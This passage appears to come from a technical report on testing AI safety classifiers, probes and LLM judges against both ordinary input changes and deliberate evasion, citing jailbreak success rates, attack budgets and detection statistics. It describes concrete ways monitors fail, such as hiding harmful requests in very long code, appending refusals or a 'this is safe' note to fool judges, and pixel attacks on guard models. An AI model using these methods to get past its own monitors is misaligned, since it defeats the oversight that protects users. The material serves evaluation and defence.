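The drop to 1.4% shows that this attack was weak, although the researchers conclude that detection stays strong under it and even improves. An attacker who has the reworded prompts also has the originals. Trying both versions succeeds on at least 4.9% of the prompts, and on as many as 6.3% if no prompt works in both versions.

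Rewording may have made the attack less successful partly because it changed prompts that already worked. About 99 original prompts got past the input filter, but only 48 reworded ones did, so rewording spoiled at least 51. A competent attacker would have left those alone. The procedure also pursued the wrong goal, since it used only the similarity score and ignored the filter's final decision and the model's answer. Chang and colleagues suggest that rewording a prompt to look less like known jailbreaks may also remove what made it effective. This is plausible, and it is a reason to keep only the changes that help.

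Every adaptive test should try each item unaltered first. The measured success rate then cannot fall below the rate for unaltered items, and a rate only slightly higher suggests that the attack needs improvement.

A second test in the same study had a similar problem. The researchers added one of five fixed texts to each jailbreak prompt to confuse the filter. The most effective text roughly doubled the miss rate, from 6.9% to 14.1%. They found no sign that the added text had taken control of the filter, and attributed most of the increase to the text making the prompts look less like known jailbreaks. Whatever the cause, the extra misses matter to the operator only if the altered prompts still work, and the study doesn't report how many produced harmful answers.

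### Attacks that adapted to something else

An attack can adapt to one system but not to another. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an activation probe that the AI company Reflection AI built to detect cyber misuse of its language model, Beam. The attacks came from Shade, an automated attacker from the company Gray Swan that revises its attempts as it goes. Shade had succeeded in 1,282 of 15,507 attempts (8.27%) to get Beam's help with 88 harmful tasks. Reflection AI's researchers replayed these successes with the probe switched on and counted as blocked any that it flagged by the end of the answer. The replayed attacks had adapted to Beam but not to the probe, and only 87 still succeeded, or 0.56% of the original attempts.

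However, Shade had adapted to Beam's own safeguards and received no feedback from the probe, so its attacks were static with respect to the probe. Alfano and colleagues say this, and describe the result as a measure of how many recorded attacks the probe intercepts. A reader who saw only the phrase "adaptive attacks" in their summary could easily think the 0.56% measures more than that.

The two percentages are also shares of attempts, whereas an attack success rate is a share of goals. Without the probe, Shade succeeded at least once on 77 of the 88 tasks (88%). With the probe, 16 tasks (18%) still had at least one unflagged success. Shade made about 176 attempts per task, so a small chance of success per attempt was enough to succeed on many tasks. An attacker who could see which attempts the probe flagged would probably succeed on more tasks than Shade did with the probe in place, and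 could start from the 87 attempts that it missed.

The replay may also overstate the probe's performance because the probe's training data included conversations supplied by Gray Swan. If some of them resembled Shade's attacks, the probe had an advantage it would not have against an unfamiliar attacker.

Any report of such a result should include the false alarm rate. At the threshold used for the replay, the probe flagged 5.4% of the harmless conversations in the main test set and 0.56% of a separate set of ordinary coding sessions.

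### Attacking the whole system

An evader has to get past every part of a deployed system and still receive something useful. Testing one part alone can therefore overstate the risk, because another part might have stopped the attack. For example, the synonym attack on GuardrailAgent reached its own target on 232 prompts, but another part of the input filter caught most of these. Such a test can also understate the risk, because it misses ways that parts fail together.

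The timing of an alarm also matters, because Reflection AI's trial service sends users each piece of text as soon as the probe has scored it. If the probe raises an alarm halfway through a harmful answer, the user has already seen the first half. When only alarms raised before the answer began are counted, 0.72% of attempts succeeded, compared with 0.56% when later alarms are counted too.

Testers should also send their attacks through the interface that real users have. Beyer and colleagues found that widely used attack programs often fail to exclude inputs with control markers that ordinary users cannot send. They also ran GCG against the language model Llama 3.1 8B under several reasonable settings, varying details such as the conversation format and the numerical precision of the model's weights. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they left out the standard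 instructions that precede a conversation. This experiment tested the model's own refusals, but a safety classifier that reads the same conversations could be just as sensitive to these settings. Testers should therefore copy the deployed system's settings and record them.

### Success against budget

A single success rate describes an attack under only one set of conditions. Alfano and colleagues compared two automated attackers on 100 harmful cyber tasks, this time against Beam without the probe. One was PAIR, and the other was their own agent, which chooses among several ways to continue, revise or restart a conversation. Both attackers used the same language model.

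| Attacker | Queries per task to succeed on 50% of tasks | Tasks beaten within 256 queries |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 131 | 54% |
| Reflection AI's agent | 30 | 84% |

An evaluator who used only PAIR, with a limit of 100 queries, would have reported a success rate below 50%. The agent passed that level with less than a third of the queries. Beam was the same in both cases, so the attacker accounts for the whole difference. When several attackers are available, the evaluator can count a task as beaten if any of them succeeds, and add up their query budgets.

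If the attacker's success is still rising when the test ends, a larger budget would probably let them evade the classifier on more items. If it has been flat for a long time, the attacker may have run out of ideas, and a different attacker could still do better.

Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at either the same budget or the same success rate. Classifiers being compared should likewise each face an attacker who has the same resources and can adapt to that classifier. If testers spend a month developing attacks against one classifier and then replay them against another, the second has been tested only against static attacks.

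The curve also needs margins of error. In an example from Beyer and colleagues, 75 successes on 150 prompts give a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 58%. The same researchers acknowledge that small tests can still answer large questions. If an attacker succeeds on 48 of 50 items, those 50 are enough to show that the classifier has a problem.

### Checking the successes

When a test involves thousands of attempts, an automated judge, normally a language model, usually decides which ones succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined how well such judges assess the answers that attacks produce. The researchers ran five kinds of attack, including plain repeated requests, on four language models. They used a judge called StrongREJECT to pick out apparently harmful answers, and people then labelled 6,642 of these. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful.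 The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its description of the scores also fits 22% being harmful.

The researchers then tested four other judges on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On answers to plain requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger Gemma 27B. Another judge's AUC on Llama's answers ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack, so a different threshold would not have helped much.

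The paper attributes the failures to three kinds of distribution shift. Attacks can produce garbled or unusual text (attack shift), each model has its own style (model shift), and some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, may be harder to recognise than others (data shift). The judges had agreed well with people when developers validated them on more ordinary answers.

The result does not mean that judges are no better than chance in general, because StrongREJECT had already classified every answer in the set as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. But testers count the answers that a judge classifies as harmful as successes, so errors among them distort the attack success rate. The study cannot show how many real successes judges miss, because nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT classified as harmless.

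One method in the study made up to 10,000 randomly altered attempts per request, which gave the judge many chances to wrongly count one as a success. In one comparison, this method had the highest success rate based on the judge's decisions, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its judged successes that people confirmed.

That correction is useful but rough. Suppose a judge marks attacks on 60 of 100 items as successful, and people confirm a quarter of those successes. If the tester stopped at the first judged success for each item, the corrected rate is 15%. But the attacker might have found a real success by continuing. If an item has five judged successes, each with an independent 25% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. An unreliable judge can therefore also make an attack look weaker than it is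 by ending the search too early, so the paper advises testers to collect several judged successes per item.

Using several judges does not solve the problem, because for some requests in the study the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Disagreement is still a useful sign that a human should read the answer.

These findings suggest the following checks by people:

- If there are few judged successes, read all of them, and count an item as beaten only when a person has confirmed at least one.
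- If there are too many, read a random sample for each combination of attack and model. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 examples for each new attack or defence. If people confirm 70 of 100, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points.
- Read a sample of judged failures too, mainly from attempts that the classifier let through, because real successes can hide there.
- As with reworded prompts, use two readers who do not know the classifier's verdict, and hide the attack method from them too.

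One sample for the whole test is not enough, because judges' errors vary with the attack and the model. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million answers and found that, for particular attacks, the measured success rate differed by up to 25 percentage points depending on the judge.

The readers also need a clear standard for judging answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not work. This suits a study of whether models obey, but it may overstate the danger of an answer. Cunningham and colleagues instead required an answer to meet at least half as many criteria for useful detail as an unprotected model's answer did. They also measured how much two attacks on their earlier filter impaired the model. Its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one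 attack and to 49% with the other. Getting past a filter can therefore make the model much less capable, though the difference between the two results suggests that a better attack might impair it less.

### Making acceptable content trigger alarms

Some attackers want the classifier to raise false alarms, perhaps to disrupt a competitor's service or get other people's posts removed. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, studied this attack on four guard models that check images together with text. In their scenario, an attacker publishes harmless-looking pictures with small changes to the pixels. Other people download the pictures and use them in ordinary requests, which the guard model then blocks.

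The attacker does not know what people will ask about the pictures, so the researchers tested them with new requests, such as asking for help with editing. With full access to the guard model and larger changes to the pictures, the researchers made it reject 76% to 86% of them. On Llama Guard 3 Vision, the attack's success rate on one set of photographs was 99% with the requests used to prepare the pictures and 83% with new ones. An evaluator who reused the original requests would have overestimated the danger.

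The attack depended heavily on access to the guard model. Pictures prepared for one of the four models fooled the others less than 4% of the time. Keeping a guard model secret therefore gives an operator some protection, but operators who use a publicly available model should assume that attackers can prepare pictures for it. Shi and colleagues prepared each picture for a single guard model, so their results do not show whether one picture could be designed to fool several.

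Ordinary image processing gave little protection. Under a stricter limit on pixel changes, 78.4% of the pictures triggered false alarms on Llama Guard 3 Vision. The rate was still 71.2% after JPEG compression at quality 75 and 61.4% after smoothing.

The same six steps work for this goal with the labels reversed. The evaluator starts with acceptable items, lets the attacker alter them, and measures the share of items that have an altered version the classifier labels harmful even though it is still acceptable. Reviewers have to confirm that the altered pictures still look harmless. But the operator's response has to differ because the people who submit these pictures are usually victims. Automatic penalties for repeated alarms would punish them and help the attacker.

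### When nobody gets through

Many red-teaming exercises end without the testers achieving their goal. This result shows only that these particular testers did not achieve that particular goal with the access and budget they had. It does not give a probability that the classifier is safe.

When a test for benign shift finds no misses, the upper limit it gives on the miss rate depends on random sampling, and red teamers' attempts are not a random sample of what future attackers will do. Cunningham and colleagues recorded about 198,000 attempts on their newest filter without a universal jailbreak. The same calculation would put the upper limit at about 1.5 successes per 100,000 attempts, but that figure would mean little because the next attacker may have an idea that none of the testers had and, once it works, can use it every time.

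A long search by skilled people is still better evidence than an afternoon's attempt. Cunningham and colleagues give enough detail to compare four versions of their system. They counted a *high-risk vulnerability* whenever one strategy drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
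| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two such filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Probe followed by a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The newest system has the lowest rate in the table, which suggests an improvement but does not prove one, because the numbers are small. At the oldest system's rate, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The evidence of improvement over the second system is weaker still. The exercises also differed in other ways, including the models that the filters protected and, for some, the questions and the rewards for testers.

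The time testers take to find a vulnerability can be as informative as the number they find. Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the oldest system were universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours to find. The only universal jailbreak for the second system took 100 hours. This is a substantial improvement, but one person working full time could put in 100 hours in less than three weeks.

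The third system shows that a filter can still have weaknesses when one group of testers finds none. Participants in Anthropic's *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, made 569,000 attempts on the filter without finding a universal jailbreak. But expert red teamers working outside the programme found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Attackers have often broken published defences too. Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that attackers who adapted to the defences beat ones whose developers had reported strong results. A successful attack is more conclusive than a failed one, because one confirmed jailbreak proves that the system can be beaten for what that attack cost. FAR.AI's results are therefore more conclusive for the two models that were broken for under $300 than for the two that were not broken.

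Different testers can find different weaknesses, so it helps to use more than one group. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving American and British government testers access to its systems at several stages of development. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it may need to stop attackers more sophisticated than any it can currently simulate. The company hopes to develop largely automated red teaming that outperforms the hundreds of people in its bounty programme combined. Until such a method exists, if bounty participants find no weaknesses, that is only weak evidence that a classifier would stop attackers with a government's staff and money.

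## What the two tests show when run on the same classifier

Several studies have tested the same classifiers against both ordinary changes in their inputs and deliberate attacks, and found that the two results are somewhat related. But classifiers with similar miss rates on ordinary material can differ widely under attack, and a fix for one problem can leave the other unsolved or make it worse.

### Google DeepMind's probes

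Kramár and colleagues ran 13 probes and three prompted language models on the same sets of cyber prompts. Five of the sets contained harmful prompts:

- *Short attacks* are plain requests for help with a cyberattack, up to 10,000 tokens long, which security experts collected and labelled.
- *Long-context attacks* are similar requests that the researchers placed before, after or inside a huge body of program code. Harmless prompts built in much the same way averaged more than 900,000 tokens.
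- *Multi-turn attacks* are invented conversations that start harmlessly and become malicious over several messages.
- *Known jailbreaks* are the short attacks after the researchers applied a list of published jailbreak methods to them.
- The *red-teaming set* consists of short attacks that a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrote as narratives.

Nobody kept or dropped a short or long-context prompt according to whether a classifier caught it, so these two sets test performance on plain requests and under benign shift. The other three test attempts at evasion. The table shows the misses of five of the classifiers:

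| Classifier | Short attacks | Long-context attacks | Known jailbreaks | Red-teaming set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 13.69% | 99.13% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 3.33% | 35.50% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 8.74% | 20.65% |

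The averaging probe gives every token the same weight, so a short harmful passage counts for little in a long prompt, like the threatening letter in the lawyer's case file. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. In its simplest form, it computes

score = Σⱼ exp(*a*ⱼ) *v*ⱼ / Σⱼ exp(*a*ⱼ)

where *v*ⱼ is the score of token *j* and exp(*a*ⱼ) is its weight. This helps, but only up to a certain length. Suppose that each harmful token gets 150 times the weight of a harmless one, that harmful tokens score +2 and harmless ones −1, and that a total above zero counts as harmful. If a prompt has 100 harmful tokens and 1,000 harmless ones, the harmful tokens hold 15,000 of the total weight of 16,000, and the prompt scores about +1.8. With 900,000 harmless tokens they hold 15,000 of 915,000, and the score falls to about −0.95.

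The rolling-window probe avoids this by averaging over each stretch of ten neighbouring tokens and using the highest average, so harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute a harmful passage. It missed 3.03% of the long-context attacks, though the researchers trained it only on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts cut its miss rate on them from 87.88% to 1.34%, at 22 times the training cost.

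Neither repair helped nearly as much on the red-teaming set. The original attention probe missed 187 of the set's 431 prompts (43.39%). The rolling-window probe missed almost the same share, 42.46%, and the attention probe trained on long prompts missed 153 prompts (35.50%).

Even this modest improvement may not be reliable. For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes that differed only in their random starting values, then kept the one that did best on separate data. Another 100 might have produced a different best probe with different weaknesses. The published error bars are wide, and they apply only to a weighted combination of all the error rates. The improvement of 8 percentage points on the red-teaming set could therefore be due to chance, although the improvement of 87 points on long prompts is far too large for that.

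The rolling-window probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash both missed 8.58% of the short attacks, but the probe missed twice as much of the red-teaming set as Gemini did. Across all 16 classifiers, the rank correlation between misses on short attacks and misses on the red-teaming set is about 0.6, where 1 would mean the classifiers rank in the same order on both and 0 would mean no relation. For long-context attacks and the red-teaming set, the correlation is about 0.4.

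Some of this connection may arise only because some classifiers flag more prompts of every kind, and so miss fewer harmful ones of every kind. For example, one probe missed none of the long-context attacks and only 3.94% of the red-teaming set, but it also flagged 43.97% of the long harmless prompts.

The attention probe missed 2.40% of the known jailbreaks but 9.98% of the plain requests from which the researchers had made them, so the jailbreaks mostly made the requests easier to detect. The 2.40% figure alone is therefore a misleading measure of how well the probe resists attackers, since someone trying to get past it would do better to ask plainly than to use these jailbreaks. The averaging probe missed 70.48% of the same jailbreaks.

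Kramár and colleagues call the red-teaming set adaptive, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each narrative in one pass, without feedback on whether a classifier had caught it. The researchers had first tried a procedure with up to ten rounds, in which the attacking model received feedback on whether its earlier attempts had got past the monitor and produced a harmful answer. This worked less well than repeating the first attempt the same number of times, so they dropped the feedback.

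An automated search did improve the attacking model's instructions, raising its success rate from 20% to 26%, so the set reflects some selection. It is still closer to a static attack than an adaptive one, and a skilled attacker with feedback from the probe would probably get more prompts through.

An attacker who learned that the attention probe misses most harmful requests in long prompts could also paste a harmful request into a large body of code, and would get past the probe about 88% of the time on the first try. Whether the request then succeeded would depend on the language model's own safeguards. The repairs for long prompts therefore closed off one attack, but they did little against the rewritten requests.

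### Judges of harmful answers

The contrast between the two tests can be much sharper. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four publicly available judges on 100 answers that people had already labelled, half of them harmful.

To test ordinary variation, the researchers had a language model rewrite each answer as a bulleted list, a news report or a story, with instructions to keep the meaning. A person who labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels agreed with them at least 99% of the time. To test attacks, the researchers left the harmful content in place and added one of three fixed texts to the answers. One was a message to the judge saying that the answer was safe. The other two were long refusals, placed either after the answer or both before and after it.

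| Judge | Unchanged | News report | Story | "Safe" instruction | Refusal after | Refusals before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 12% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 4% | 2% | 6% | 8% | 28% |
| HarmBench's judge | 12% | 24% | 36% | 12% | 24% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 52% | 70% | 50% | 28% | 90% |

Someone choosing among the four judges by ordinary performance would have picked WildGuard, which had the fewest misses on the unchanged answers but the most under attack. With a refusal added, it labelled all 100 answers safe. HarmBench's judge missed six times as many unchanged answers as WildGuard and three times as many stories, but its highest miss rate across the three attacks was 24%, the lowest maximum of the four judges.

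With only 50 harmful answers, each miss adds 2 percentage points to the miss rate. WildGuard's increase from 2% to 12% on stories is five more missed answers, which could be chance. The difference between HarmBench's 24% and Llama Guard's 28% is two answers, too few to tell which is better. WildGuard's change from one miss to 50 is too large to be chance.

The HarmBench judge's good result under attack also depended on the length of the added text. When Eiras and colleagues extended the refusal to at least 8,000 characters, the judge's miss rate rose to 94%. The reversal in the ranking therefore holds for attacks with short texts. The experiment doesn't show which judge would do best against an attacker with no length limit, because the researchers tried the longest texts only on HarmBench's judge. A fair comparison would give the attacker the same maximum length against every judge.

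The same attack can lower one judge's miss rate and sharply raise another's. Adding a refusal after the answer cut ShieldGemma's misses from 50% to 28%, perhaps because the added text made it more likely to flag content. An attacker who noticed this would use a different text. ShieldGemma's average miss rate across the three attacks is 56%, but an attacker who picked the most effective one would get 90% of the answers through.

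Selene Mini, a general-purpose judge, failed in a different way. The instruction that hardly affected the four specialised judges increased Selene Mini's miss rate from 6% to 90% and its false alarm rate from 16% to 90%. The instruction more or less reversed the judge's verdicts rather than making it more lenient, which would have reduced false alarms.

In these static attacks, the researchers themselves added the texts to the answers. A real attacker would need to control the model that writes the answers, or find a prompt that makes it add the text. Eiras and colleagues think this is feasible for at least some models, but their experiment tests only the judge.

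### Picture matchers and deepfake detectors

Picture matchers can handle ordinary edits almost perfectly and still fail against a skilled attacker. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested eight matchers that use neural networks. They measured how often each one missed a picture after seven kinds of ordinary edit, such as light cropping, rotation by two degrees and JPEG compression. They also ran an attack program that had full access to each matcher and searched for small pixel changes that would prevent a match. Before any repair, no matcher missed more than 0.8% of the edited pictures on average, but the attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of pictures.

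The researchers then added a defence with two parts. The matcher compares many copies of the two pictures with random noise added, and takes a majority vote. In addition, the owner of a picture alters it slightly before publishing it, in a way that makes later copies harder to disguise. The results for five of the matchers were:

| Matcher | Ordinary edits, before | Ordinary edits, after | Attack, before | Attack, after |
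|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 0.0% | 7.7% | 100% | 20.6% |
| SSCD | 0.5% | 23.6% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SimDINO | 0.1% | 8.9% | 100% | 43.7% |
| HybridHash | 0.0% | 0.5% | 100% | 1.0% |
| C-PDNA | 0.8% | 0.3% | 94.2% | 0.0% |

The defence greatly reduced the attack's success, but most of the matchers became worse at recognising ordinary copies. SSCD worsened most, missing 79.3% of lightly cropped pictures, up from 2.0%, and 69.0% of slightly rotated ones, up from 1.3%. It still missed no JPEG-compressed pictures. One plausible explanation is that the alterations made before publication help only while they stay in their original positions, and cropping and rotation move them.

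SSCD's 23.6% average weights all seven edits equally, so it is not a benign miss rate. On a platform that compresses every picture but whose users rarely crop or rotate, the defence would raise the miss rate only slightly. If users crop 15% of uploads, as in the earlier example of a picture matcher, cropping alone would raise it by almost 12 percentage points. To decide whether the defence is worthwhile, an operator needs to know how often each edit occurs on its platform.

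The attack figures also average over three limits on how much the attacker may change. Across all eight matchers, the attack succeeded on 0.09% of pictures under the strictest limit and 30.8% under the loosest, though the loosest limit left the pictures visibly damaged. These averages make the defence look slightly better than it is, because they include a matcher called C-PDQ. With the defence, the attack never succeeded against C-PDQ, but C-PDQ also treated every pair of unrelated pictures as a match.

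Sun and colleagues also prove that no change totaling up to about 0.3 can prevent a match. The strictest attack limit was 40 on the same scale. The guarantee doesn't cover cropping or rotation, which change a great many pixels.

The defence is also limited in practice because a platform can't alter an abusive picture before its first publication if somebody else published it. The majority vote doesn't require such alteration, but the attack still succeeded 43.8% of the time when the vote was used alone.

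For detectors of AI-generated images, an excellent result on ordinary pictures was no protection either. Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, ran seven recent detectors on a fixed set of attack images. Earlier researchers had made these by adjusting an image generator until stand-in detectors accepted its pictures as real. Four of the results were:

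| Detector | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on the attack set |
|---|---|---|
| FIRE | 100% | 50.0% |
| Directionality | 98.9% | 48.7% |
| NPR | 95.2% | 54.8% |
| D³ | 86.7% | 81.9% |

FIRE and Directionality did no better than guessing on the attack set. D³ had the lowest ordinary accuracy of the four detectors and by far the highest accuracy under attack. Ordinary accuracy would therefore have been a poor guide to choosing a detector that could withstand this attack. The results don't show that accurate detectors are more fragile, because the ordinary accuracy figures come from different collections of images, and D³'s is for unfamiliar kinds of images, which are harder.

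### Compression on top of an attack

Ordinary processing and attacks also occur together, because a platform compresses an evader's picture like any other. Testing each separately does not establish the miss rate for both together. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of harmful pictures after compression and 40% after an attack. If the two effects were independent, it would miss 1 − 0.95 × 0.60, or 43%, of pictures that had undergone both. But compression could erase the attacker's changes and bring the rate below 40%, or destroy evidence that the attack had left intact and raise it well above 43%.

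Compression can disrupt an attack or weaken the detector, depending on its strength. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, attacked three detectors that check how accurately part of an image generator can reproduce a picture. Without compression, changing pixel values by three or four steps out of 255 generally reduced the detectors' AUC to 50% or less. JPEG compression at quality 90 then improved detection slightly because it disrupted the attacker's changes. Stronger compression harmed the detectors more than the attack, and blurring showed a similar pattern. The tests used only 300 generated and 100 real images, so exactly where the benefit disappears is uncertain.

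A platform should not rely on even this slight protection, because an attacker who knows that the platform compresses pictures can look for changes that still work after compression. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, used attack images they had prepared to survive JPEG compression at quality 80.

Their main interest was in recognising such images. They cropped each picture in three ways, recorded how much the scores of eight detectors changed, and trained a classifier to tell attacked pictures from clean ones by these changes. It had an AUC of 98.1% and raised false alarms on fewer than 0.5% of clean generated pictures. Then they tried it on pictures with an unknown history, after estimating how strongly each had been compressed:

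| Estimated JPEG quality | Unattacked pictures flagged as attacks |
|---|---|
| 90 or more | 6.7% |
| 80 to 89 | 10.5% |
| 70 to 79 | 23.0% |
| 60 to 69 | 43.1% |
| 50 to 59 | 71.7% |
| Below 50 | 87.2% |

Compression changed the detectors' scores much as an attack does. On services that compress pictures, such as Facebook, X and Telegram, a large share of the pictures this classifier flags could be ordinary uploads. Kim and colleagues later found a better signal, which separated attacked from clean pictures with an AUC of 81% to 98%. It also failed once compression lowered the quality to about 70.

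A combined test therefore needs four versions of each harmful item: unchanged, processed, attacked, and attacked then processed. Processing comes last because the platform handles the file after the attacker has finished with it. The attacker should know what the processing does and be able to test attempts with it switched on. The evaluator also needs acceptable items with and without processing to measure the false alarm rate in both conditions.

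Text classifiers also need to be tested on distribution shift and evasion together. Kramár and colleagues tested long prompts and jailbreaks separately, so their results don't show how often the probes would miss a jailbreak inside a long prompt.

### When one repair helps with both

Some repairs improve both results, and the best evidence comes from the deepfake detectors. Shahjahan and colleagues redesigned D³ to depend less on what a picture shows. It also examines a version with most of the picture's content removed and a version cut into shuffled and rotated patches. It measures the statistics of fine and coarse patterns, including kurtosis, which reflects how often extreme values occur. The training images varied widely in content, and the researchers compressed or blurred many of them at random. The training set contained no attack images, but accuracy on the attack set rose from 81.9%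 to 97.15%.

The new training images included ordinary fakes from the same source as the attack images, so familiarity may account for some of the gain, but probably not all of it, since versions of the detector with simpler statistics reached only 79% to 85%. The redesigned detector also worked well when the attacked images had been through ordinary edits. Its average precision, a measure of how well it ranks fakes above real pictures, was 98% both without edits and after JPEG compression at quality 75, and 95% after cropping.

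A repair can help with both benign shift and evasion when they share a cause. NPR, which relies on relations between neighbouring pixels, did badly both after Facebook's processing and on the attack set. Compression disturbs those relations unintentionally, and an attacker who adjusts the generator may disturb them too. A detector that used more stable evidence would lose less accuracy in either case. The long prompts are a clearer example, because harmless code dilutes a probe's score whether a programmer or an evader pasted it in.

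Matchers can benefit in the same way. Adding the defence to C-PDNA, which its developers had trained to tolerate small changes, cut the attack's success rate from 94.2% to zero and slightly improved recognition of ordinary copies. That improvement amounts to only a few pictures, so it is safer to conclude that the defence did not make C-PDNA worse at recognising ordinary copies.

After a shared cause of failure is removed, an attacker can still look for another. The redesign raised D³'s average precision only from 85.7% to 87.3% on a different collection of attack images, made by adding noise. Shahjahan and colleagues also made a preliminary attack on an older detector to which they had added the new statistics. When they aimed the attack at kurtosis, the share of fakes it caught fell by about 30%. The original attack images could not have revealed this weakness, because their makers had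 never seen the repaired detector.

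## Finding the cause of a failure after deployment

Unlike an evaluator running a test, the operator of a deployed classifier does not know how each item came about. When the classifier lets something harmful through, the operator has to work out why from the item, the logs and the history of the system. The cause determines which repair is worth trying.

### Reconstructing the miss

When a user reports a picture and a reviewer recognises it as a copy of one the platform has banned, the investigator first recovers the banned original and the copy exactly as the user uploaded it, because the platform compresses the version it displays. For a language model, the investigator recovers the whole conversation and, if possible, the plain request behind it. The investigator also needs the score, the threshold and the classifier's version at the time, and must check that the classifier returned a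 valid verdict, since a token limit can leave a monitor's answer empty.

If a trained classifier misses the original, the alteration did not cause the failure. Otherwise, the investigator applies ordinary transformations to the original, at the rates at which they occur in use, and counts the misses. For the hypothetical picture matcher with a benign miss rate of 2.8%, about 280 of 10,000 ordinary copies would get through without anyone trying to evade it, so one more such miss could be explained without deliberate evasion.

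The investigator can then undo the changes in the missed copy one at a time to find which one caused the miss. If that change is a crop that a popular app makes by default, benign shift is the likely cause. If it is a faint pixel pattern that no ordinary software produces, somebody probably designed it, though perhaps not the person who uploaded this copy.

### Repeated attempts and linked accounts

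The strongest sign of evasion is a series of attempts in which someone changes the input after each refusal and stops once a version gets through, because that person has used the classifier's verdicts to select a version. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists other traces worth logging, such as invisible characters inside words and text that breaks into unusually many tokens. These can also have innocent causes. For example, Persian spelling and some emoji use invisible characters.

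Trying again after a refusal is weak evidence of deliberate evasion, because many people do it. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) classified 3,046 messages that users sent immediately after a language model refused a request. Of the messages that contained any text, 58% repeated or reworded the request and another 20% used jailbreak-style tactics. After an answer, only 6.5% used such tactics. These rates may be lower elsewhere, because the conversations came from public research services that attract enthusiasts and testers, and Kireyev studied only the riskier prompts.

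A retry can also succeed with an unchanged prompt, because language models choose their words partly at random. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) studied story requests in one of the same collections and found that unchanged resends escaped refusal about 36% of the time for the average user. These refusals came from the models themselves, but a safety classifier that is a language model can vary in the same way.

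The absence of retries doesn't rule out evasion, because a user whose prepared jailbreak works on the first try leaves no refusals in the log. Deshmukh and colleagues grouped prompts that were versions of the same story request. In 83.1% of the groups that contained a jailbreak, the earliest version already had one. Most of these users apparently started with a jailbreak instead of developing one after a refusal.

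Links between accounts are ambiguous too. The same researchers often found nearly identical prompts coming from different IP addresses, which could mean one person using several networks or several people copying from the same forum. They treated the addresses as one user, which is reasonable for studying how people write but would be a poor basis for suspending accounts.

### Recent changes to the system

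Next, the investigator runs the item through the system as it was before the latest change. If the old version catches it and the new one misses it, the change caused the miss, even if evaders later exploit it. The comparison has to cover more than the classifier. Zhang and colleagues list configuration changes and refreshed document indexes as sources of drift, alongside changes in what users send.

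Timing also helps identify the cause. If misses jump among unrelated users on the day of an update, the update probably caused the increase. A newly discovered evasion trick is more likely to appear on a few accounts first and then spread.

### Stating a confidence

The evidence rarely settles the cause, so the investigator should attach a probability to it. Bayes' rule combines how common evasion is among misses, called the prior, with how much more often the evidence occurs in evasion than in ordinary cases:

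P(evasion | evidence) = *p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Here *p* is the prior probability of evasion, *a* is the share of evasion cases that show the evidence, and *b* is the share of ordinary cases that show it. Suppose 5% of misses are evasion, and a run of near-identical retries precedes 40% of evasion cases but only 0.1% of ordinary ones. Of 10,000 misses, 500 are evasion and 200 of these show the run, as do about 10 of the 9,500 ordinary misses. A miss that follows such a run therefore has about a 95% probability of being evasion.

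That result depends heavily on the 0.1%. During an outage, people press "send" again and apps repeat failed uploads automatically. Deshmukh and colleagues found that, among sensitive prompts, 17% of those following a refusal were unchanged resends within two hours, as were 8% of those following an answer. The probability falls quickly as ordinary retries become more common:

| Ordinary cases with a run of retries | Probability of evasion |
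|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 68% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 17% | 11% |

The last row is only an illustration, because a single resend is not a run and some people who sent a prompt again were probably trying to evade refusal. But an operator who measured ordinary retries on a quiet day and used that figure during an outage would accuse many innocent people.

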